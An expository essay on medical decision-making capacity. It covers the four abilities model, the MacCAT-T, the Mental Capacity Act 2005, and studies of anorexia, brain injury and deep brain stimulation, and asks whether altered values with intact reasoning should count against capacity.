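# Decision-making capacity when a person's values are altered but their reasoning is intact

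## What a capacity test measures

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In medicine, an adult who has capacity may accept or refuse a treatment, and her doctors must respect her decision. If she lacks it, someone else decides for her, usually a relative or a guardian. Many writers say "competence" instead. Some use "competence" for a judge's finding and "capacity" for a clinician's, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats the two as interchangeable in medical settings, and the difference does not affect the dispute over values.

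The idea of decision-making capacity developed with informed consent in the second half of the twentieth century, when doctors and researchers began asking patients to make decisions that had previously been made for them. Once patients had the right to choose, there had to be a fair way to tell who was able to. An assessor who wrongly finds capacity leaves a vulnerable person unprotected, while one who wrongly denies it takes away a person's power to run her own life.

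In the Court of Protection's *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald had to decide whether a woman, C, could refuse dialysis after her kidneys failed following a suicide attempt. One of her doctors put the chance of her kidneys recovering at 85 to 95 per cent, while another expected her to die within five to ten days if dialysis stopped and her kidneys did not improve. The judge found that she had capacity and dismissed the hospital's application to treat her. Had he found otherwise, he could have authorised dialysis in her best interests, and if she resisted, the doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness each time. Under English law, a court may override a refusal like C's only if the patient lacks capacity, however unwise the refusal is.

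Capacity is assessed separately for each decision, so a person may be able to choose a meal or a flatmate but unable to choose between two operations. The underlying abilities come in degrees, but the verdict is either that the patient has the final say or that someone else does.

### The four abilities

Most clinicians and theorists use the four abilities model, which defines capacity as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum derived the list from United States case law, according to *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016), which reviews the arguments over whether the list is complete.

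Suppose a surgeon offers a retired bus driver an operation for cataracts.

- **Understanding** is taking in the relevant facts. The driver can say in his own words that the surgeon would replace a clouded lens, that most people see better afterwards and that a few see worse.
- **Appreciation** is recognising that those facts apply to oneself. A man who repeats everything correctly, then adds that his own eyes are fine and the bulbs in his kitchen have gone dim, understands without appreciating.
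- **Reasoning** is using the facts to compare the options. He sets some weeks of eye drops and a small risk to his sight against being able to read and drive again.
- **Communicating a choice** is the least mental of the four. He says yes, or shakes his head, and the surgeon can tell which he means.

Appreciation is the ability people most often mistake for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could tell her surgeons that they wanted to amputate and that they thought she might die otherwise. She also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood the facts but did not believe they applied to her.

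Theorists keep these standards modest because a test that most adults failed would be useless. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wanted appreciation to include a sense of what it would be like to live in each possible future. But psychologists have found that people are poor at predicting their own feelings, so applying that requirement strictly would disqualify too many people. Theorists define reasoning loosely for much the same reason.

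### The statutory test in England and Wales

Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has its own list of four. A person is unable to make a decision if he is unable:

- "to understand the information relevant to the decision", which includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing (an explanation in simple language or with pictures will do);
- "to retain that information", if only for a short time;
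- "to use or weigh that information" in reaching a choice; or
- "to communicate his decision", by speech, sign language or any other means.

Parliament meant the last item to apply to very few people. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of locked-in syndrome, a rare condition that leaves some people awake but unable to communicate at all, and add that the item does not cover someone who can blink for yes and no.

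A person who fails any one item lacks capacity, but only if the cause is "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". The Act also presumes that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities.

The English test adds retention to the American list and does not list appreciation separately. Some researchers read "use" as covering appreciation and "weigh" as covering reasoning, and on that basis have used American assessment tools with English patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus that the two lists are equivalent.

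Section 3 of the Act does not mention values. They appear in section 4, which requires anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity to consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's decision. So an assessor who follows the statute asks what a patient cares about only after the patient has failed the test.

### How the MacArthur interview scores answers

The most widely used tool for assessing the four abilities is a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. The clinician tells the patient about her condition, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits and the alternatives, and asks questions along the way. Each answer earns 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if it is partly adequate and 0 if it is inadequate. Each ability has a separate total, with a maximum of 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation,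 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no pass mark. The clinician considers the four totals in relation to the decision the patient faces and makes a judgement.

The reasoning questions test whether the patient can name consequences of the options, compare one option with another, and work out how a consequence would affect her daily life. The clinician then checks whether her final choice follows from the reasons she gave, but does not score the reasons themselves. A patient who says she cares about her garden above everything, and refuses a hospital stay so that she can water it, is being consistent.

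Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997), in *The MacCAT-T*, tested the interview on 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched people without mental illness. As a group, the patients did significantly worse on understanding and reasoning, though many did as well as the comparison group. Low scores were associated with symptoms such as disorganised thinking, hallucinations and disorientation. A summary sheet in the University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* reports close agreement between three raters over 40 interviews, with scores of 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

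These samples are small, but later research has supported the tool, and it is generally thought to detect the four abilities well. Agreement between raters is not evidence about whether capacity requires anything beyond those abilities.

### Beliefs, reasoning and values

A person's beliefs are what she takes to be true, and her values are what she thinks matters and treats as reasons for acting, as distinct from passing desires. She reasons from her beliefs and values to a choice. Hermann and colleagues distinguish deciding on the basis of a false picture of reality from accepting the evidence and then deciding on the basis of a judgement about what is worth having.

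The psychiatrists in C's case disagreed about this. The two whose evidence favoured the hospital thought that she could not use or weigh her prognosis, because she was convinced that she would never recover. That would be a fault in her beliefs, or in her ability to revise them. An independent expert recorded her as saying that she knew she could get better and did not want to, which expresses a value. His report was weak, because it gave no reasons for its conclusion and C had taken an opioid painkiller about two hours before making the remark. But the legal effect of her refusal depends on which reading is correct. The Court of Protection held that a person who can use and weigh the information may decide how much weight to give it, including none.

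The judge said that a person may bring "his or her own values or outlook" to the information. C's values were at least long-standing. Her daughter described a life organised around looks, money and what C called her "sparkly" lifestyle, and C had said for years that she would not let herself grow old. The meaning of "own" therefore mattered little in her case, but it would matter much more if a drug or an illness had given C her outlook a month earlier.

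### When only the weights change

In an invented example, a man has joined a trial of a treatment that acts on the brain and must decide whether to continue. He gives staying as he is a weight of 0.6 and helping research a weight of 0.4. He scores each option from 0 to 1 on how well it serves each aim, multiplies each score by that aim's weight, and adds the results for each option.

| | Staying as I am | Helping research | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
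|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Withdraw | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

At first he would withdraw, which scores 0.58 against 0.48 for continuing. If the treatment itself then lowers his weight on staying as he is to 0.3 and raises the other weight to 0.7, he would continue, by 0.69 to 0.34. A smaller change would also have reversed his choice, since with these scores he switches as soon as the weight on staying as he is drops below about 0.53.

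*Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* describes a version of the MacArthur interview for research volunteers, and the man would do well on it both times. He understands what the trial involves. He appreciates what it will do to him, since he still scores continuing at only 0.2 for keeping him as he is. His reasoning is sound, and his choice follows from his reasons. He would not lack capacity under the statute either. A court might accept that the treatment had disturbed the functioning of his brain, but the disturbance has to leave him unable to understand, retain, use or weigh information, or to communicate his decision, and it has not. Understanding and appreciation bear on the scores in the table and reasoning bears on the arithmetic, but the weights are his to set.

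In real cases, a person's values seldom change alone. A deeply depressed person may stop caring about her future and also become unable to picture recovery, and an assessor may detect the second problem when testing appreciation. Still, there is clinical support for the idea that the weight people give their preferences can change. Hermann and colleagues quote one author who holds that moods act on preferences mainly by "regulating their relative weights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman with severe depression who refused electroconvulsive therapy, which had helped her before, because she had become so frightened of it that she would rather die. Even if fear had reordered her values, which would be hard to establish, her refusal was consistent with what she now cared about most. A similar puzzle arises in some cases of anorexia nervosa, where the person reasons well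 in pursuit of thinness.

Some writers argue that the existing criteria already cover this case, because weighing properly means giving each consideration the weight it deserves, and a person with badly wrong weights has not really weighed anything. The English judgment supports the opposite view, and under this proposal the assessor would have to decide which weights are right. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Buchanan and Brock add a requirement that a person have a minimally consistent and stable set of values, because nobody can compare risks and benefits without some conception of what is good. This requirement excludes someone whose priorities change by the hour, but the man in the trial meets it if his new weights remain stable.

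Writers disagree about whether capacity should also require that a decision be authentic, meaning that it expresses the person's own values. Defenders of a procedural account, who look for faults in how someone decides and not in what she values, say it should not, because assessors who may judge values will tend to find incapacity in people who disagree with them. Others discount pathological values, meaning those that a mental disorder has produced. Others ask whether a value fits with the person's character and long-term commitments. Some would test how she values, by asking whether she has access to her values, can reason with them and act on the result, or whether she can resist a single mood or fear that would otherwise determine her decision. An assessor could also ask directly whether the choice is a prudential mistake, meaning a bad one for her from her own perspective.

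Anyone who makes authenticity a condition of capacity must explain how an assessor could recognise it, and whether a person whose values have changed keeps the right to decide while others argue about whether the new values are authentic. No doctor can yet change a patient's 0.6 to 0.3 without changing anything else, but an editor might be able to do so in an emulation, a software model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking.

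## Patients whose values changed while their reasoning did not

Anorexia nervosa is the standard example in the debate over values and capacity. People with anorexia restrict their food until they are dangerously underweight, and they fear gaining weight so much that some refuse treatment when they are close to dying of starvation. Many can still explain the illness, its dangers and the reasons for treating it. A clinician who checks the four abilities may find nothing wrong with how such a patient decides, yet doubt whether the wish to stay thin even at the risk of death is her own.

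### Ten patients and the MacArthur interview

Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) studied ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*. The patients took the MacCAT-T, which nobody had tried on people with anorexia before, and filled in five short questionnaires about their symptoms. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a discussion of the study, the researchers suspected from their clinical work that the MacCAT-T might not work well in this group. They therefore added semi-structured interviews, which follow a list of topics but let people talk at length, and identified themes in the transcripts.

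The patients did well on the test. According to *Appreciating anorexia* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 2006), they generally understood what anorexia was and what it could do to them, typically had no difficulty processing information about treatment, and usually did not deny having a disorder.

In the interviews, some patients said that they would rather die than gain weight. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* (Ahlin Marceta, 2018) reprints longer passages from them. One patient was asked how much her weight and size mattered. She said that she would call them unimportant for anyone else, because her friends were all different sizes, "but just for me it's different", and she could not explain why. Her general view of what matters about people's bodies had not changed, but she made an exception for her own.

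Another patient said that part of her had not believed she might die. She was not in hospital or at an extremely low weight, so she thought the warning might become true if she lost another half a stone (about three kilograms). She added that her life was narrow and unhappy by then and that "to be honest I also didn't care". Her belief that the risk did not yet apply to her is a matter of appreciation, while her second remark reflects how little she had come to value her life. Both pushed her towards refusing treatment, and an assessor could not tell from the refusal alone how much each contributed.

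Patients also described anorexia as part of who they were, and recovery as losing part of themselves. Tan and colleagues grouped the patients' accounts into difficulties with thought processing and changes in values, and concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that traditional legal tests do not capture. They later called the changed values pathological.

The study included only ten people, so it cannot show how common its findings are. Most of the patients were also at an age when values are still forming, which makes it harder to tell what their values were before they changed. The researchers found problems with thinking as well as with values, so the study is not evidence that anorexia alters values alone. It does show that patients can do well on the usual capacity test while saying things that would worry almost any clinician.

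### Twenty-nine women and the "real" self

The same group then interviewed 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it, and published several papers on the interviews. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) report in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* that the women came from four treatment centres in southern England and were aged 15 to 26, with a median age of 17. Their self-reported body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height and is healthy between about 18.5 and 25, ranged from 12.4 to 28.4. Some were therefore severely starved when interviewed, while others had regained all the weight they needed.

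According to The Hastings Center's *Study of Women with Anorexia Nervosa Finds Inner Conflicts* (2011), almost all the women interviewed talked about a real self and how anorexia related to it, although the interviewers did not ask about authenticity. One described a constant battle between her anorexia and "the real me, the logic part of me". Many thought of the illness as separate from themselves, and some said that other people's support helped the real self gain strength.

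Not everyone separated themselves from the illness so clearly. Ahlin Marceta quotes a woman who described two bits of herself "that are you all the time", one terrified of food and the other wanting to get on without the fear. Another said that anyone who took the anorexia away would be taking "part of my identity", and asked what she would be left with. A third felt that the illness had made her meaner, though she could still be selfless at times. In *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, doctors at the Amsterdam University Medical Centre describe a similar conflict in their most severely ill patients, who struggle between what they want for themselves and what they want while the illness is at its worst.

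Many of the 29 had resisted treatment but were later grateful for it. One said that while she was ill "there was no way I would have let anybody" treat her, and that she now hated to think she might have been left alone because she had said no. All 29 thought it right to override a refusal to save a life. Several argued that a person with anorexia who accepts a high risk of death is usually expressing the disorder and not her true or settled view.

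This is strong testimony, but most of it comes from women who were in treatment. Of the 29 women, eight were inpatients, 18 were day patients or outpatients, one was waiting for treatment, and two had turned it down. Women who had refused help and kept away from clinics, or who had died, could not take part. Fifteen said they had at some time lost their freedom to choose about treatment, although only two had ever been under a formal legal order, so many were looking back on pressure from people they still depended on. Gratitude after recovery would be ambiguous even with better sampling, because a grateful woman is judging by her current values, which treatment helped to give her.

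Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, used detailed interviews with women in the same age range to describe problems in their decisions about food and weight. The women had trouble acting on what they decided. Anxiety could overpower their beliefs, so that the real grounds for a decision differed from the reasons they gave for it. The conflict between their feelings and the evidence made their preferences and beliefs unstable, which left them unsure who they were. Hope and colleagues concluded that some of these problems reduce competence, a narrower claim than that inauthentic wishes are incompetent. According to the Hastings Center, the researchers had said in the earlier paper that the difference between a real and an inauthentic self is not necessarily the same as a lack of capacity and does not by itself justify overriding a refusal. They thought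 persistent inner conflict was better evidence of incapacity.

It is also unclear how many of the women's values were new. In another interview study, *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, participants linked extreme thinness to things they had long admired, such as discipline, hard work and achievement. One of them, who called herself competitive, said that being the thinnest person in the room was "quite an achievement". The illness also made it harder for participants to live by their values about other people. Anorexia may have given someone like the competitive participant a new outlet for an old ambition and allowed that ambition to crowd out her other values. In the terms of the invented drug trial, her aims would be the same as before and only their weights would have changed.

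### Whether starvation also clouds thinking

If starvation damages reasoning, anorexia is a poor example of intact reasoning with altered values. The largest capacity study, by Elzakkers and colleagues, covered 70 adult women who were on average 27.3 years old and had been ill for 8.6 years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. With the MacCAT-T the figures were 43 and 25, which accounts for 68 of the 70. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites these figures to argue against the blanket claim that people with anorexia cannot decide about their own care.

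The ordinary standards detected some difficulty in roughly a third of these women and none in the rest, although the group's average BMI was only 15.5. *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa*, a review of research on people who have trouble identifying and describing their feelings, describes the follow-up of 56 of the women after one year and 50 after two. Those who had begun with full capacity were by then only mildly ill. Those with diminished capacity had also gained weight, but they were still moderately ill, were more likely to have needed inpatient treatment, and had not become any better at identifying their feelings. The capacity ratings evidently picked out something that mattered for recovery, but they cannot show whether the women with full capacity had altered values.

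General tests of thinking have found less damage than one might expect. *Evaluation of cognitive function in patients with severe nervosa* reports the results of a short battery of cognitive tests given to patients before and after medical stabilisation at ACUTE, an American clinic for people with severe eating disorders. At the start, the patients as a whole did not differ significantly from healthy controls (p = 0.094). Their average score then rose from 94.1 to 97.1, a statistically significant gain, but both scores were within the normal range, and some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice. The clinic concluded that the women had no cognitive deficits at the outset. This slightly overstates the result, because patients with the restricting form of anorexia, who limit their food without regular bingeing or purging, did differ significantly from the controls (p = 0.043).

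The iaedp Foundation's *Measuring Cognitive Function in Adults with AN* summarises a study by Maria Seidel and colleagues in which adults with long-term anorexia did better than healthy volunteers in two areas and may have had better concentration and more accurate reasoning. But when Keeler et al. (2022) interviewed 11 people with anorexia and 10 who had recovered, they described poor brain function and difficulty thinking. Other researchers have found that patients are slow to switch from one rule or habit to another and tend to focus on details, such as the meal in front of them, at the expense of what recovery would bring. The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that severe anorexia can alter competence early in starvation.

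These findings are compatible if the difficulty is limited to one topic. A woman may solve a reasoning puzzle faster than her doctor and still be unable to think flexibly about lunch. A cognitive battery of word lists and number sequences would not reveal this difficulty, even though it affects the decision she has to make.

### Changes with a physical cause

Doctors can more easily attribute a change to something outside the person's own history when they can point to a lump in the brain or an electrode. Burns and Swerdlow described the best-known case in 2003, and Ahlin Marceta retells it. A 40-year-old man suddenly developed a sexual interest in children. He had a tumour in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, which helps people to control impulses. The interest disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour. When the interest later returned, doctors found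 that the tumour had grown back. Few cases in psychiatry have such good evidence of cause, because the symptom came and went with the tumour.

The case is a much weaker example of changed values. A sexual urge is a desire and need not be a value. Burns and Swerdlow reported that the man knew his behaviour was wrong but could not restrain himself, so he seems to have kept his moral outlook while losing his self-control. The title of their report also mentions constructional apraxia, which is difficulty in copying or assembling shapes, so the tumour was affecting more than his desires. Doctors examined him to find out what was wrong with his brain, not to test his capacity to make a medical decision.

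Ahlin Marceta compares that case with a gentler one from the neurologist Oliver Sacks. A 90-year-old woman who had always been quiet and shy began to make jokes and flirt with young men because of untreated syphilis. She enjoyed the change and did not want to lose it. Her new outlook does look like a set of values, since she endorsed it and wanted to live by it. But Sacks was telling a patient's story, not formally assessing how she weighed her options, so it is unclear how much of the change was disinhibition, the loosening of ordinary restraint that brain disease can cause.

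Some patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio showed the opposite pattern, performing normally on tests while their lives fell apart. Hermann and colleagues recount that these patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and had fully recovered their intellectual abilities. They still made disastrous decisions in complicated everyday situations because they could no longer use their feelings to judge what was worth choosing. Of all the evidence from brain damage, this bears most directly on the question, since it shows that a person can keep her intelligence and lose some of her ability to value things. It does not show that she acquires different values, as a real counterpart to the man in the drug trial would.

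### A choice between two states

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues published a Dutch case involving a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to stimulate his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in movement. The stimulation relieved his movement problems but eventually made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, the mania subsided, but he became so disabled that he could not leave his bed.

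No stimulator setting gave him both movement and a stable mood. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was not making him manic, and they judged him competent to do so. He chose the stimulation and the hospital.

The setting mainly changed his mood, and through it his judgement, his energy and what seemed worth doing. Mania makes people grandiose and reckless, so his reasoning changed along with his priorities. His doctors were concerned that the device altered his competence. The case still matters to the debate because he could also consider the question in a state in which clinicians trusted his judgement, and in that calm state he chose a life in which he would be manic. Had the doctors asked him only while he was manic, he might well have given the same answer,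 but they would have had good reason to discount it.

Similar problems arise in research on brain stimulation for anorexia, where the condition being treated may shape the patient's consent. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, an ethical framework for such trials, notes that a person may value being thin more than life itself even though her intellect is intact. It also notes that she may be unable to choose recovery even if she wishes for it, and unable to act on the choice once she has made it, which are difficulties separate from her values. It recommends starting with the research version of the MacArthur interview and then exploring the patient's motives, hopes and expectations in depth.

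### Capacity after a brain injury

Families often say that a relative with a frontal brain injury has become a different person. Gareth Owen and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical assessment of decision-making capacity in acquired brain injury with personality change*, interviewed six such patients at length. Some could describe their own problems accurately, but this knowledge was not always available to them (or "online", as the researchers put it) when they made a decision. A hypothetical patient might tell a psychologist on Monday that he has spent recklessly since his accident, then hand his savings to a stranger on Tuesday without thinking of that problem.

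A clinician who questions a brain-injured patient about his finances in a quiet room may find that he understands and reasons well. Owen and colleagues argued that he may still be unable to appreciate the relevant information, or to use and weigh it, when he has to decide. On that view, an assessor who looks for the problem in the right place can find that he fails the existing test without asking whether his values are authentic. Six interviews can show that this happens and that an interviewer can detect it, but not how many brain-injured people it affects. The study also leaves open what to do about a patient whose injury has made him selfish or indifferent but who is fully aware of this when he decides.

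### How cleanly values and reasoning separate

Good evidence shows that a person's intelligence can survive while their priorities become alarming. There is much less evidence that priorities can change while everything else involved in a decision stays the same, partly because the MacCAT-T takes a patient's stated reasons as given. If Hope and colleagues are right that anxiety can determine a patient's choice and that the reasons she gives may not be the real ones, a high score shows that she can justify her choice coherently, but not that she made it for those reasons.

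Beliefs and values are also hard to separate in what patients say. One woman with anorexia said that she was fat at 49 kilograms and had to lose five to get back to a normal weight, a claim a doctor can check against a chart. Another said that at 45 kilograms she would have a pot belly and "look awful", which is partly a prediction about her body and partly a judgment of it. An assessor who interprets such remarks as false beliefs will find a failure of appreciation, while one who interprets them as a harsh standard of beauty will find a value that the patient is entitled to hold. The psychiatrists in C's case disagreed in much the same way about whether she could not imagine recovery or did not want it.

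Clinicians usually meet these patients after the change, with no record of what they cared about before, and have to rely on the patients' memories or their families'. A single assessment may also show only one side of a conflict that will look different a week later. The Parkinson's patient is unusual because his doctors could compare him in two states within a short time, but his mania had altered much more than his priorities.

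No one in these reports clearly changed only in what they cared about while keeping all of their beliefs, self-control and flexibility of thought. The closest cases are the women with anorexia who have full capacity by every available measure and would still risk death to stay thin. They may have changed only in their values, but the tests they passed were not designed to detect the impairments that anorexia seems most likely to cause.

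## The case for testing abilities alone

Defenders of the four abilities model would not make the test harder, even though a patient can pass it and still prefer to die rather than gain weight. They hold to value neutrality, the rule that an assessor must not judge capacity by whether a person's values are good or usual, and they worry about how a harder test would affect other people.

In *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, Tarasenko-Struc imagines a patient so devoted to football that he considers losing a foot worse than death, and who refuses an amputation that would save his life. However bizarre this value is, his doctors may not override him if he understands what he is refusing. The same rule protects an adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. If assessors could ask whether these values were sound, or were really the patient's own, they would have a way to overrule both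 patients.

People with a psychiatric diagnosis have particular reason to want this protection, because until recently doctors commonly assumed that a serious mental illness ruled out valid consent. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, describes a 1994 English case in which a man with schizophrenia, who believed he was a world-famous doctor, refused the amputation his doctors advised for gangrene. The court held that his delusion did not affect this decision and that he could refuse.

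There is also a practical argument for testing abilities alone. Most assessments fall to one clinician with little time and few resources, who can ask a patient to explain the risks of an operation and judge whether he understands them, but has no comparable way to tell whether a preference belongs to his real self. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, wants to add a condition about resisting the pull of a single emotion, but he agrees with defenders of testing abilities alone that an assessor should not decide which outcomes are good for a patient.

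The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress offer an account of autonomous choice that suits this position. On their view, a person chooses autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and a substantial degree of each is enough. They do not add a condition of authenticity. People often act on wishes they have never examined or would rather not have. A woman may choose to buy a cake, for example, while wishing she did not like cake. A theory that required people to identify with every wish they act on would count very few choices as autonomous.

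Their account does allow for some psychiatric cases, because a controlling influence can come from inside a person as well as from other people. A compulsion that left a patient unable to eat might therefore make her refusal of food non-autonomous. It is harder to say the same of the man in the invented drug trial, because the treatment altered his weights but nothing controls him when he later uses them to decide.

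### What a new criterion would have to prove

Appelbaum does not rule out additions to the four abilities model, but he puts the burden of proof on those who propose them. They must show that a new criterion is sensitive (it picks out people who lack capacity), specific (it does not pick out people who have capacity) and reliable (different assessors reach the same verdict about the same patient).

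Specificity matters a great deal when the problem is rare. Suppose that 1,000 patients refuse treatment and pass the usual test, but 50 of them lack capacity for a reason it misses. A new criterion with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would identify 45 of the 50. It would also wrongly identify 95 of the other 950, so about two in three of the people who lost the right to decide would lose it by mistake.

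Reliability is an obstacle too. Hermann and colleagues were persuaded that nobody can measure emotions reliably enough to use them in an assessment. In *The ability to value*, Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) think assessors could test for problems with valuing, but accept that this would require reliable and observable signs.

The demand is fair, but the existing test meets only part of it. The MacCAT-T has good evidence of reliability, but researchers cannot measure its sensitivity and specificity without an independent way to know who lacks capacity, which they do not have. Banner points out that developers calibrate such instruments against the judgement of expert clinicians, and that clinicians often disagree when they assess patients without the instrument. If an expert doubts the capacity of an articulate patient with anorexia who scores well, researchers cannot tell whether the instrument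 has missed something or the expert is mistaken. So a proposed criterion could fail Appelbaum's demands because researchers lack an independent standard, which also prevents them from showing that the four abilities meet those demands.

### How much the existing abilities can catch

Many hard cases involve a failure that the test already covers. Tarasenko-Struc describes a 20-year-old woman with anorexia who insists that her real problem is a damaged digestive system and refuses a feeding tube because she thinks it would make the damage worse. She fails on appreciation, so the assessor need not ask what she values. In one of Banner's cases, a woman refused an emergency Caesarean section because she denied that she was pregnant. In another, a patient refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two adult children.

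Some lawyers think that a loss of self-control also falls under the existing abilities. The legal scholar Stephen Morse made this argument about criminal defences, as Craigie and Davies discuss in *Problems of Control* (2018). A person with an intense desire may be almost unable to think about anything except satisfying it. Morse regards this as a problem of rationality, because the person cannot consider the alternatives or weigh them coherently. He would have courts interpret tests of reasoning more broadly rather than add a separate test of control. The Scottish Law Commission took a similar view in 2004, when it recommended replacing "know" with "appreciate" in the insanity defence. The Law Commission of England and Wales disagreed in 2013, citing compulsive hoarding as a loss of control that irrational thinking does not always explain.

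The English phrase "use or weigh" gives assessors more discretion than the American list. Harcarik and colleagues welcome it as a step towards assessing how people reason with their values, though they admit it is hard to define and apply.

But none of this applies to some patients. Tarasenko-Struc also describes a 34-year-old woman who has admired thinness since adolescence. She accepts that she has anorexia and has given up tennis, travel and most of her friends for it. Her doctor tells her that she will die within a year without psychotherapy, but she is willing to take the risk because she cannot imagine her life without the illness. She holds no false belief about her condition, and her choice follows from what she cares about. Gough notes that researchers who have found problems with thinking in anorexia and depression do not claim that every patient has them, so a defender cannot assume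 that this woman has a hidden one.

### Whether an assessor can avoid judging values

Critics of value neutrality argue that assessors already judge patients' reasons. Banner imagines a man at traffic lights who is told that a lorry is speeding towards him through the red lights. He understands, and then steps into its path. We would conclude that he had failed to use the information. We cannot see his reasoning, so we infer this from his not responding as he should have, assuming he wanted to stay alive.

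Clinicians are in the same position when they decide whether a patient has used or weighed a prognosis, because they have to judge whether the information had the right kind of effect on the decision. Banner means that there ought to be a reasonable connection between what the patient hears, believes, values and decides, not that the patient must decide as the clinician would. She sees no way to turn this "ought" into a measurement of mental functions. Such judgements can concern beliefs, values or emotions. For example, a clinician may think that a patient's fear is out of proportion to the risk when the treatment seems routine only to the clinician.

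Her legal examples support her argument. In a 1990s case, a woman with depression and borderline personality disorder refused to eat and explained her reasons clearly and rigorously. The judge treated the woman's "very self-awareness and acute self-analysis" as grounds for doubting that she had made a true choice. Presumably, a poor explanation would also have counted against her.

Requiring a mental impairment also limits how neutral the test can be. English judges accept that a patient without an impairment may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". If two people gave the same odd reason for refusing surgery, only the one with a diagnosis would have to defend it.

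A defender can accept most of this criticism and still keep the abilities test. Clinicians do make a judgement when they read a patient's reasons charitably and ask whether her choice follows from them, but it is a much weaker judgement than deciding whether her values are good. Banner proposes no new criterion. She admits that no clear standard separates a pathological influence from an unusual but legitimate one, such as religious doctrine, and asks only that clinicians recognise the judgements they are making.

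Hass (2022), in *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, makes the more ambitious claim that excluding judgements of a patient's values is rationally impossible. He argues that people set up procedures to promote something they value, such as autonomy, and that each step serves that value. To the objection that such a procedure can still be neutral about the patient's values, he replies that a rule that assessors must ignore her values gives the values behind the rule priority over hers, and may have serious consequences for her.

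This shows that neutrality rests on a moral commitment, which few of its defenders would deny. They favour the rule because they think people should be free to live by their own values. That commitment does not require the assessor to judge the patient's values, just as a commitment to democracy does not require a returning officer to judge the candidates.

Hass also describes a patient with lifelong severe depression who refuses treatment for an early cancer because the cancer will free him from the depression. Hass thinks that doctors acting on this refusal must decide either that the patient is making a serious mistake or that he is not, and that there is no "value-free third way". But a doctor can honour a Jehovah's Witness's refusal out of respect for his right to decide, even if she believes the refusal is a terrible mistake. This is a moral choice, as Hass says, but it does not require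 her to form any view of his religion.

Banner's argument is a more serious objection because it concerns how assessors apply the test. If "use or weigh" leaves them this much discretion, a rule against judging values may not stop them from doing so and recording the result as an inability to use or weigh information. English cases about anorexia give some idea of how often this happens.

### Anorexia in the English courts

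Paragraphs 4.21 and 4.22 of the Mental Capacity Act's Code of Practice deal with people who understand information but cannot use it, and mention anorexia. People with anorexia may understand what will happen if they do not eat, but "their compulsion not to eat might be too strong for them to ignore" (quoted in Craigie and Davies). Judges reasoned in much the same way before the Act and have continued to do so. In *A Local Authority v E*, the judge found that E understood the information about her treatment but could not weigh it, because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought.

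Gough objects that "too strong to ignore" also describes the reasons behind many sound decisions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Pugh, in which a woman has very mild recurring headaches. An operation might cure them but has a 90 per cent chance of killing her. She cannot ignore that risk, and she refuses, as almost anyone would. Someone may also be unable to ignore a feeling but still be able to consider what counts against it and act differently. Gough thinks the wording also encourages assessors to confuse a patient who does not use information with one who cannot.

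A lawyer could reply that Sue can't be found to lack capacity because she has no impairment of the mind or brain. But suppose she also has depression. Her refusal would be just as sensible, and the Code's phrase would fit it just as well, so an assessor who relied on the phrase would need another reason to let her decide.

In *North East London NHS Foundation Trust v Beatrice and Edward* (2023), Mr Justice Mostyn considered the case of an intelligent woman who was living on 260 calories a day and knew she would die if she continued. According to *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a summary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, he held that she understood the risk of death but could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating more. He called her anorexia a "figurative terrorist" that had destroyed this ability.

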